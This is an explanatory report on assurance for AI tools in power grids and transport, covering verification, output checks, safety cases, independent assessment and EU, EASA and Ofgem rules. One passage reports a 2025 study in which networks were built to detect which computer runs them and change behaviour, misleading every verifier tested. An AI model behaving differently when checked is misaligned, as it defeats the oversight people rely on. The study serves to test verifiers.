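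A grid of 793 nodes is still small compared with the 2,100-node model of the Entergy network that researchers used to test decision trees in 2007. The calculation by Venzke and colleagues is also hard to apply to the congestion adviser, because it assumes a fixed network and the adviser is meant to change the network. Repeating the five-minute calculation for a million breaker configurations would take about nine years on one laptop.

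### What a proof leaves open

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. One property that 35 ACAS Xu networks failed was too strict. The networks were behaving acceptably, but they tend to repeat their previous advice and so don't always return to "clear of conflict" at once. The rule that no recommendation may overload a line is too weak on its own, because an adviser that never recommended anything would satisfy it. The supplier therefore also has to prove or test that the adviser relieves overloads.

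Proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. If a line carries 430 MW but its meter reads 380, a verified model will give an answer that is acceptable for 380. Engineers can allow for small errors by proving the property for every reading within, say, 5 per cent of the true value. This method doesn't work when a breaker's position is recorded wrongly, because the error changes which lines the model treats as connected. The proof also doesn't apply once the grid leaves the range of inputs it covers, so the adviser still needs a runtime monitor.

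The software in the control room may also differ from the mathematical model that the verifier analysed. Computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the number format and the order of the calculation. In single precision, a common format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that used such differences to detect which computer they were running on and change their behaviour. The researchers could mislead every verifier they tested, so a buyer who distrusts a supplier cannot rely on a proof about the model alone. Because they designed the networks to deceive, the result doesn't show that ordinary rounding often causes dangerous errors.

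Verifying the program itself would close this gap, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that general software verifiers perform poorly on large networks. Verifiers can have rounding errors too. Katz and colleagues added checks to keep these small in their verifier, Reluplex, but acknowledged that they could not guarantee its soundness.

### Following one recommendation through a check

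A company that cannot prove enough about the adviser can check each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Suppose lines A, B and C run in parallel and together carry 240 MW. Line A has half the impedance of B or C, so it carries 120 MW while they carry 60 MW each. The limit is 100 MW for line A and 150 MW each for B and C. A fourth line, D, is identical to B and C but switched out. The adviser recommends opening line A.

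A separate checking program confirms that the measurements are recent. It then calculates the power flow with A open and finds that B and C would carry 120 MW each, which is within their limits. It applies the N-1 rule by removing each remaining line in turn. If B failed, C would carry all 240 MW, so the program blocks the recommendation and displays the reason. The adviser then proposes alternatives.

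| Action | Loads afterwards | Loads after the worst single failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A | B and C 120 MW each | 240 MW on the remaining line | Blocked |
| Close D | A 96 MW, the others 48 MW each | A 120 MW, the others 60 MW each | Blocked |
| Close D and open A | B, C and D 80 MW each | 120 MW on each remaining line | Approved |

The order of switching also matters. If the operator opens A first, a failure before closing D would put B or C 90 MW over its limit. Closing D first limits the possible overload to 20 MW on A, so the program should check each step as well as the final state.

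On a real grid with 1,000 components, the check would take about 20 seconds at 20 milliseconds per calculation, which is acceptable when the operator has several minutes. Relying on a conventional power-flow program slows an AI tool down, and the study by Giraud and colleagues indicates by how much. On the 793-node grid, a network that predicted all the voltages itself was about 60,000 times as fast as the full optimisation. A network that predicted only the generator settings and left the rest to a power-flow program was 140 times as fast. But the slower method supplied every load exactly, while the faster one, even with the new training, matched the active power of individual loads with an average accuracy of only 85 per cent. Most grid companies would probably accept the slower method.

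A safeguard can also correct an output instead of blocking it. If a model sets a generator to 520 MW and the generator's maximum is 500 MW, software can reduce the setting to 500 MW. Giraud and colleagues point out that this works for generator settings but not for voltages and line flows, which nobody sets directly.

Independent checks on an AI tool's output can reduce the evidence a regulator requires about the AI itself. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA writes that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", the formal process of showing that a tool can be relied on. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA wants the organisation to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

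This position covers tools that approved aviation organisations use, and does not exempt every AI system on an aircraft. It also sets a demanding condition, that the output be verified fully and independently. A program would not meet it if it checked the adviser's line loads but not the adviser's effect on voltage, or if it used the adviser's own estimate of those loads.

### Simple controllers and protection systems

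An operator can wait for another recommendation, but a moving vehicle needs a working controller at every moment. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse thoroughly. It is unrelated to the simplex method in Reluplex. The complex controller stays in charge while the simple one could still bring the system back to safety. A decision module monitors this and switches to the simple controller before that ability is lost. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used well-understood control laws from the older 747.

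Railways apply a similar principle in automatic train protection, which brakes a train if the driver or an automatic driving system does not. If v is the train's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration they can guarantee, the distance needed to stop is

vt + v² / 2a

A train travelling at 40 metres per second (144 kilometres per hour), with a 2-second delay before braking and a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared, needs 1,080 metres to stop, 80 during the delay and 1,000 while braking. If the protection system intervenes two seconds late, with only 1,000 metres left, the train will pass the stopping point at about 41 kilometres per hour.

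Railways also have interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for two trains. An AI dispatching tool that works through the interlocking could cause long delays, but it should not be able to send two trains towards each other on the same track. The tool's developers therefore have much less to prove about safety than the developers of the interlocking.

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb or descend. It locates nearby aircraft from their radio transponders, so it can catch a mistake by a controller on the ground. But people have to know which instruction takes priority. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew was instructed to climb by TCAS and to descend by the controller. They descended and hit a cargo aircraft whose crew was descending on the advice of its own TCAS. The collision killed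 71 people.

### Whether safeguards make explanations unnecessary

There is a good argument that an operator does not need to know how a model produces its outputs if a safeguard stops every dangerous one. In the example above, the safeguard also provides an operational explanation of its own, because it shows the operator that C would have to carry 240 MW if B failed.

The argument is weaker when the safeguard and the model share data. Suppose the adviser makes 30 errors a year and the checking program catches 95 per cent of the errors it has the data to detect. If the program has correct data for all 30, an average of 1.5 errors a year will get through. But if ten of the errors come from wrong data on breaker positions, which the program also uses, all ten will get through, along with an average of one of the other 20. The program then catches only 63 per cent of the 30.

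On the afternoon of the 2003 North American blackout, faulty data disabled a grid safeguard, the software that the regional coordinator used to estimate the state of the grid and test it against possible failures. The software had the wrong status for a line, so it could not produce a valid result. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to restart the automatic runs, and after that a second line's status was wrong. The software was fully working again only about two minutes before the wider collapse began.

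In June 2009, a faulty track circuit on the Washington Metro failed to detect a stopped train. The system controlling the following train's speed relied on that circuit to keep the two apart. The second train hit the first, and nine people died. A protection system with another way of locating trains might have prevented the collision. For the adviser, the checking program could compare each breaker's recorded position with the flow on the line, since a line recorded as disconnected should not be carrying 80 MW.

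A safeguard can also approve an action whose dangers it does not calculate, such as a rapid rise in voltage. This risk grows when the adviser searches many options. If the safeguard wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous configurations and the adviser considers 100,000 dangerous ones, about 100 will pass. Some may look unusually good because the safeguard leaves out their dangers, and the adviser may then rank them above safe ones.

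An explanation from the adviser could help an alert operator notice some of these mistakes, but the checking program could usually show the same predicted loads.

Timing is harder to fix. A check that takes 20 seconds would be too slow for a collapse like the Iberian one. Blocking actions can also be unsafe, because an overloaded line will eventually disconnect if the program keeps rejecting recommendations. The company therefore has to decide in advance when operators should stop waiting and use a prepared plan, and the operators need enough practice to carry it out.

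Engineers still need to understand the model even when the safeguard works. If the share of blocked recommendations rises from 1 to 5 per cent, they can tell that something changed, but not whether it was a new power station, a broken meter or a bad software update. A development explanation could help them find the cause.

A good safeguard therefore removes much of the operator's need for explanations from the model, but only for errors the safeguard can detect in time. The supplier can find out which errors those are by feeding in faults. On a network with 400 lines, it could record each line's status wrongly in turn, run the adviser and the checking program on the faulty data, and simulate every approved action with the correct statuses. Any action that breaks the N-1 rule in that simulation is an error that both programs missed.

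## Safety cases and independent assessment

The buyer of the congestion adviser may have test results, a checking program, a runtime monitor and trials with operators, but must still decide whether these justify using the tool. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

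### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the checking program blocks every action that would overload a line". The evidence might be a test in which the program blocked all of 2,000 dangerous actions. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the 2,000 actions resemble the ones the adviser will propose. A doubt is a reason the claim could still be false. For example, if every test used correct breaker positions, nobody knows what the program does when a position is wrong.

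Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with one top claim that depends on several smaller ones. If claim i has a probability dᵢ of being false, then

P(at least one claim is false) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m

If a safety case rests on four claims that are each 95 per cent certain, there could be up to a 20 per cent chance that at least one is false. If the doubts are instead 1, 1, 1 and 20 per cent, more work on the first three can reduce the total by only 3 percentage points. Developers can rarely justify such exact probabilities, but the sum is a good reason to look for the most doubtful claim before working on the others.

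### A short case for the congestion adviser

The top claim might be that the adviser does not raise the risk of an N-1 violation within its ODD. To support this claim, the supplier needs to know how often operators breach the N-1 rule without the adviser. Suppose engineers simulate five years of the operators' own decisions and find 40 breaches, or 8 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.7 to 10.9. Suppose also that all 30 of the adviser's wrong recommendations last year would have breached the rule.

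| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser rarely recommends a breach | Test results: 30 wrong recommendations in 3,650 | 20 of the 30 came on only 50 maintenance-day recommendations |
| The checking program blocks most breaches | Output checks: it blocked 19 of the 30 | **Weakest link:** 10 of the other 11 came from wrong breaker positions, which the program also uses |
| The adviser gives no advice outside its ODD | Monitor performance: it caught 95 of 100 exits | The supplier simulated the exits |
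| Operators decide at least as well with the adviser as alone | Operator trials: they accepted 86 of 90 good recommendations and 9 of 10 bad ones | The trials lasted hours, not months |

The checking program misses 11 bad recommendations a year. The trials give little reason to expect operators to catch them, so a cautious assessor would assume that operators carry out all 11.

Operators also still decide alone when the monitor raises a false alarm (355 times a year), when the checking program blocks a recommendation (19 times), and when they reject a good recommendation (about 160 times). At their usual rate of 8 breaches in 3,650 decisions, operators would add about 1.2 breaches in these 534 cases. That brings the total to about 12 breaches a year, compared with 8 before, so the evidence contradicts the top claim.

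The supplier could strengthen the weakest part of its case by comparing each breaker's recorded position with the flow on its line. If that catches eight of the ten data errors, the total falls to 4.2. But eight out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate from 49 to 94 per cent. At 49 per cent the total would be 7.3, within the operators' range, and the claim would remain unproven.

A larger test could raise the lower limit. If the supplier recorded each of 400 lines wrongly in turn and the comparison caught 320 of the errors, the limit would be 76 per cent. Even at that limit, the total would be about 4.6, below the operators' range.

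The 534 decisions that operators make alone may be harder than average. If operators breached the rule twice as often in these cases, the total would be about 5.8 and the claim would be uncertain again. The safety case should record this remaining doubt, and the company should count breaches in these cases during the first year.

The top claim covers only the ODD, so it could be true even if the adviser caused a blackout during one of the five exits a year that the monitor misses. The company needs a separate claim about those exits, with its own evidence.

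### What the main methods make a developer produce

Several organisations have published methods for building a safety case or producing the evidence for it. The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. EASA calls its method for aviation learning assurance.

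| Method | Scope | What the developer produces |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | A learned component in any industry | An argument for each of six stages, from scope to deployment, with data records and test results attached |
| UL 4600 | A whole autonomous product, such as a driverless truck | A safety case, a response to long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and indicators to check in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, dataset records, an analysis of possible errors, an assurance argument and a monitoring plan |
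| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Nothing compulsory, but a way to classify how the AI affects safety and to choose suitable methods |
| Learning assurance | Machine learning in aviation | Evidence for each of EASA's objectives on data, training, the model and its implementation |

AMLAS would help the adviser's supplier with the model itself. The supplier would have to turn "do not cause an N-1 violation" into testable requirements for the model, justify the choice of training data, record the decisions made during training, and verify the model on data its developers have not used. The original guidance covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and York researchers published an extension for reinforcement learning in 2025.

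AMLAS would not cover the operators' display or the night shift's training. UL 4600 is broader and would require the supplier to consider both, but it sets no minimum performance level, so the supplier still has to argue for one.

The classification in ISO/IEC TR 5469 depends on what the AI does. If the checking program is responsible for safety, the AI adviser affects safety only indirectly, through how often it makes the program intervene. The adviser would then need less evidence than an AI that performed the safety function itself. ISO 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to add requirements. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on open-source software in safety systems, listed it as a draft in June 2026.

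Aviation regulators needed a new method partly because coverage, the established measure of how much of a program's code the tests have run, does not work for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

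Learning assurance shifts attention to how the component is trained. The developer has to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, that the component performs at the stated level, and that it handles both new inputs and slightly altered ones. Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, down from requirements to detailed design and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

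For the adviser, the W-shaped process would go roughly like this:

1. Write the requirements and the component's ODD.
2. Specify, collect and check the data, including data on maintenance days.
3. Train the model and verify it on independent data.
4. Convert it for the control room's computers and show that the conversion did not degrade it.
5. Verify the converted model, then the complete system, against the original requirements.

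Bezzecchi and colleagues add that any later change to the computers or software the model runs on requires an analysis of which objectives the developer must meet again.

EASA's objectives are easier to audit than a free-form argument, because an assessor can go through them one by one. But the objectives could omit a hazard specific to one product. A safety case can cover that hazard, though its quality depends more on the people who write it. The two approaches work well together, and Werner and colleagues use the objectives as source material for an assurance case. They acknowledge that their own framework for defining an ODD cannot support a complete case, because it meets only some of the objectives.

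Industry bodies are preparing a shared aviation standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. ELISA gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date.

### Where explanations count as evidence

Explanations can support a claim about what a model has learned. Suppose the developers claim that the adviser does not use the time of day as a substitute for line loads. Attribution charts for several thousand recommendations would be relevant evidence if the developers had tested the charts for faithfulness. Changing the recorded time and running the model again would be better evidence, because it tests the claim directly.

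Explanations are also useful for finding reasons to doubt a model, as with the husky classifier that relied on snow, but a sensible-looking explanation cannot establish that a model works.

A safety case must use test results, not convincing explanations, to show how often the adviser is right. It must also use a trial to show that explanations help operators. In the adviser's trials, operators accepted nine of ten bad recommendations, so its explanations cannot count as protection against errors, even if they are all faithful.

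EASA accepts that a developer may be unable to meet all of EASA's objectives on explainability and learning assurance. The developer can then reduce the remaining risk, for example by monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup. EASA does not allow this for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics. This distinction is sensible because a backup can compensate for a model that people only partly understand, but designing the right backup requires knowing which failures are dangerous.

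### EASA's limit on critical systems

Aviation engineers give each piece of software or hardware an assurance level based on the consequences of its failure. On aircraft the levels run from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. In its 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, EASA said it would initially accept machine-learning components only if they contained no items at level A or B. It also excluded the corresponding top levels for air traffic systems.

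EASA said it set the limit because nobody had much experience using its guidance and because there was no established way to show compliance with some difficult objectives at the highest levels. It promised to revisit the limit as experience grew. It also ruled out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component.

It is unclear whether Proposed Issue 03, the draft of June 2026, keeps the 2024 limit, which EASA did not mention when announcing the draft. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a new incentive in the draft that could lower the required assurance level by one for an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The incentive would not apply where failure could be catastrophic, and a minimum level would remain. It does not settle whether a learned component may be used at level A or B, so developers planning such a component should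 assume the 2024 limit still applies until EASA confirms otherwise.

EASA is also turning its guidance into formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU AI Act.

American regulators have started with a low-risk product. Collins Aerospace uses a compact neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The company chose this function because it is only level D. It gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The agreement is a useful precedent for advisory tools but weak evidence that the same approach would work for a system that flies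 the aircraft.

A grid company could adopt a similar limit. It might let the adviser make recommendations that a separate program checks, but keep learned components out of the protection equipment that disconnects a faulty line.

### Vehicle safety cases

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe, has drafted a regulation that would require a safety case for automated driving systems. Manufacturers would also need to maintain an audited safety management system, let assessors test the vehicle, and report safety problems after it goes on sale. A UNECE working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the commission's vehicle regulation forum, which was due to vote on it in June. If adopted then, the regulation could enter into force in early 2027.

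The requirement to keep reporting matters because approval tests cover only a small part of the situations a vehicle will meet. It also helps regulators find out whether a claim in the safety case was wrong.

Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, they respond safely to faults, the company keeps improving them, they can withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora completed the case for its route between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 and began driverless deliveries.

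Within weeks, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed but maintained that the truck did not need a person there. Outsiders could not judge this disagreement from the published safety case, because it contains the claims and the structure of the argument but not the evidence. Publication still has some value, since anyone can check whether an important claim is missing.

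### The grid sector's missing standard of evidence

Energy companies have no equivalent to the UNECE draft. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input that opened on 17 June, lists "a lack of shared understanding of what constitutes sufficient evidence" among the possible challenges in Britain's energy sector. It also mentions limited real-time monitoring and difficulty fitting AI into existing safety arrangements. These are Ofgem's early impressions from talking to the industry, and it asked companies to describe how they test and monitor AI.

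Ofgem wants assurance to cover the behaviour of the whole system as well as the model, including its connection to operational controls. The adviser's safety case shows why. Although the model had a high success rate of 99.2 per cent, the top claim failed because the adviser and the checking program used the same faulty data.

In one response, Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026), the economics consultancy suggests that companies using AI for higher-impact purposes should be able to show four things:

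- what benefit they expect, compared with the existing process or another option
- which alternatives and controls they considered, and why they chose this one
- how the system performs in use, and what would make them intervene
- how they treat consumers affected by errors

Frontier Economics also warns that having a person review the output does not prove that the review works. Reviewers may defer to the AI or lack the time, information or authority to intervene, so companies should test what reviewers change. The experiments on operators' decisions strongly support this.

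The consultancy opposes a new assurance regime until the evidence warrants one, and it does not want Ofgem to set universal error rates. Its objection to universal rates is reasonable, because some errors do much more harm than others. But companies could still agree on which evidence to provide. For a tool like the adviser, Ofgem could ask every company to compare N-1 breaches with and without the tool, and to repeat the comparison with faulty data.

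Ofgem's call for input, which closed on 12 August, introduces no new requirements. Ofgem planned to publish the outcome in autumn 2026 and, if it finds a strong case for guidance, intends to consult on the details in early 2027. British grid companies that buy AI tools before then will have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized safety cases because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to start by trying to show that a system is unsafe.

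The best-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before but had missed this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

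The congestion adviser's supplier could make the same mistake by citing years without a blackout as evidence of safety, since most breaches of the N-1 rule have no visible effect.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, so that the people responsible for the aircraft could understand and use them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to draw attention to what could go wrong.

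Independent assessors can help counter the bias, but only if they read the evidence and are willing to object. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the safety case without checking it properly.

Developers can also be required to include evidence against their own claims. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, they list reasons why each claim might be false and then try to rule them out, which makes unanswered doubts harder to hide. For the adviser, the list would include wrong breaker positions, and the supplier would have to show how many of the resulting errors still go undetected.

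Some dangers will appear only in operation, so UL 4600 calls for developers to attach measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case. The adviser's case assumes ten errors a year from wrong breaker positions, so the company could count every mismatch between a recorded position and the measured flow. If the mismatches doubled, the company would have to reopen the case even if no line had overloaded. EASA similarly wants organisations to keep using operational data to assess safety and look for trends that could erode safety margins.

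Independent assessment and indicators address different weaknesses in a safety case. A good assessor might have quickly noticed the Nimrod's unclassified hazards, while an indicator is more useful for detecting assumptions that were true at approval but later became false.

### What assessors can examine and who pays them

An assessor can read the safety case, inspect samples of the training data, interview the developers and check that the control room uses the version that was tested. New tests are particularly valuable, and a simulator is fast enough for an assessor to repeat the 109,000-scenario test with cases the supplier has not seen.

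Some evidence for a safety case is harder to obtain. The supplier may have built the AI adviser on another company's model and have no access to its training data. An assessor who visits for a week will not see how operators behave after a year of good advice. Any mistake in the grid simulator will also affect the assessment unless someone compares the simulator's results with real measurements.

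EASA wants safety-related AI systems to be open to audit by internal and external parties, including the authorities that approve them. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts may require independent assessment. A small regulator with no machine-learning specialists will probably need outside help for most of the technical work.

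An assessor hired by one company could still miss a problem that affects many. Frontier Economics points out that companies may share models, data sources or suppliers, and that a regulator is better placed to notice the same failure at several companies. If five grid companies used the same adviser and each saw the same error twice a year, the regulator would see ten cases a year.

The company under assessment often pays for the assessment. Vehicle manufacturers in Europe pay for the tests that support type approval, although the approval authority designates the organisations that carry them out, and aircraft manufacturers pay fees to EASA. UL 4600 requires independent assessment, but a company may use its own staff if they are independent enough of the developers. Assessment paid for by a supplier is weakest when the supplier can also choose the assessor, because an assessor who objects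 too often may lose business.

An experiment with environmental audits suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

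Assessing an AI tool takes more judgement than measuring smoke, so the effect might be smaller. But the design would be easy to copy. Grid companies could pay into a common fund, the regulator could assign an assessor to each tool, and a second assessor could rerun a random sample of the tests.

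## What must be disclosed, to whom, and what may be withheld

An independent assessor may see the congestion adviser's whole safety case, but most people who depend on the adviser will see only parts of it. An operator has a few minutes to decide, while an investigator needs a record of what happened. Publishing the whole case could help an attacker. The EU AI Act contains the main binding rules on who must receive what, but those rules leave large gaps for power grids and transport.

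### Grid and road-traffic systems under the EU AI Act

The Act became law in 2024, and its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is one that uses it. The amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also applies to providers outside the EU that sell into it.

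The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that controls traffic signals could fall into this category, but the software that drives a car comes under vehicle law.

In the 2024 wording, a safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect physical integrity or people's safety but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres.

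The congestion adviser is a borderline case. Its supplier could argue that it only helps operators relieve overloads and that a separate checking program protects the grid. A regulator could reply that a bad switching action might black out a town. If the supplier's argument succeeded, the Act's high-risk duties might cover neither program. The adviser would not be a safety component, and the checking program is conventional software, which would probably not count as AI.

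A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The provider must document its reasons. Relying on human review would be a weak argument for the adviser, since operators in its trials accepted nine of ten bad recommendations.

### Accuracy, limits and explanation in Articles 13 and 15

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but sets no minimum figure. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use.

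Article 13 determines what else goes into those instructions. They have to cover:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy the deployer can expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it
- circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse
- measures for human oversight
- planned changes, maintenance and software updates
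- how to collect and interpret the system's logs, where relevant

For the adviser, reporting only "99.2 per cent" accuracy would not be enough, because the supplier knows that accuracy falls to 60 per cent when a major line is out. But Article 13 doesn't explicitly require a confidence interval or the number of test cases, so the supplier could report the 60 per cent without revealing that it comes from only 50 recommendations.

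Article 13 imposes a limited duty to explain. A deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's technical means of explaining its output "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such means may have little to describe. Article 13 also sets no test of whether an explanation accurately reflects how the system produced its output, so a provider could list an untested SHAP chart as an explanation.

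These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in the products listed in Annex I, to 2 August 2028. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* notes that the omnibus also added two prohibited practices. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, reports that the AI Act keeps its risk-based approach.

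Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A grid company that bought the adviser in November 2027 might use it for years without the instructions that Article 13 requires, so it should ask for them in the contract.

Providers of critical-infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, without an outside body. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and authorities can demand to see it along with the training and test data. Authorities can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Most outside scrutiny will therefore come after a system is in use, and some systems may never receive any.

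### Vehicles, aircraft and trains

Road vehicles, aircraft and trains already had safety laws, approval procedures and specialist authorities. To avoid a second approval system, the EU chose not to apply most of the AI Act's articles to these products directly. When the EU writes new AI rules under the existing transport laws, it has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Articles 13 and 15.

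Leaving the rules to each sector makes sense because aviation engineers know more about aircraft than a general AI authority would. But Article 13 places no duty on a transport company until someone writes the rule for its sector, and sectors may move at different speeds.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already requires a manufacturer seeking approval to describe the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). European railways must assess the risk of significant technical changes and have an independent body review the assessment. This requirement could apply to an AI dispatching tool, which Annex III of the EU AI Act does not cover because its entry on traffic mentions only roads.

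Aviation has gone further with EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 15. The proposal is meant to support AI first in the aviation fields the Act names and later in others. EASA planned a second proposal to put the specifications into the rules for particular fields. Applicants can use the current text to prepare, but it isn't binding.

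### National registration and the right to explanation

Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a largely public EU database. Critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, which the Act does not require to be public. A public list of every AI tool in Europe's control rooms, with its supplier, would help an attacker choose a target. But the rule also means that residents may be unable to find out whether their local grid company uses AI.

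Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output the right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover critical-infrastructure systems. Public bodies that deploy these systems also do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights in advance.

The exclusion matters little for routine switching, which affects thousands of people but is not a decision about any one of them. It matters more if AI helps choose which districts lose power in a shortage. Suppose a tool repeatedly selected the same two districts because disconnecting them relieved the grid fastest. Residents might reasonably ask why, but Article 86 would not entitle them to an answer. The company could explain the criteria without publishing a map of the grid's weak points, so security alone does not justify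 refusing every explanation.

### Guidance in Britain and the United States

Great Britain relies on existing energy law and non-binding guidance. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) expanded its advice on transparency and explainability in May. Under Appendix 6, companies should disclose when they use AI, where its data come from, and what factors led to a recommendation or decision. People affected by a system should also be able to understand and challenge its output. On this point the voluntary guidance goes further than the EU's binding law, because it does not exclude the electricity grid.

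Ofgem says transparency does not necessarily require companies to disclose proprietary code or datasets. Under its appendix on supply chains, however, users should be able to learn where a product contains AI, how it can fail, what controls it needs and how to recognise misleading results. A company that buys AI remains accountable for it, regardless of the contract's terms.

The guidance still has some legal relevance. Licensed energy companies must meet their licence conditions whether or not they use AI, and Ofgem may consider whether they have followed standards and frameworks when it judges compliance. Ofgem's *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* also proposes good-practice guidance on assurance.

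Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review published on 8 September 2026, makes recommendations in four areas, including clear governance as systems become more autonomous. The UK government did not adopt the recommendations when they were published. Its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), issued the same day, says a later strategy will respond to them and may lead to changes in funding, legislation or regulation. It also says trust in AI for critical infrastructure will depend on robust assurance of explainability, safety, resilience and security. The government is collecting evidence until 6 November.

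American guidance is also voluntary. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a document that would help infrastructure operators tell developers and suppliers what they need. One example is a diagnostic assistant with an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and software in a product. Another is a monitoring system that watches for changes outside its "verified regions of validity", an idea close to a monitored operational design domain. NIST was still recruiting contributors to its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* in April, so a buyer cannot yet use the profile as a checklist.

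In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to demand a clear account of any AI in the products they buy and warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

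| Document | Binding? | Main disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes; high-risk duties for grids and road traffic start on 2 December 2027 | Instructions for the deployer, documents and data for authorities |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | No, it is a proposal | Evidence of AI trustworthiness for aviation authorities |
| Ofgem's guidance | No, but licence conditions are | Use, factors, limits and failure modes, in proportion to risk |
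| Yu's review | No, it makes recommendations | Depends on the government's response |
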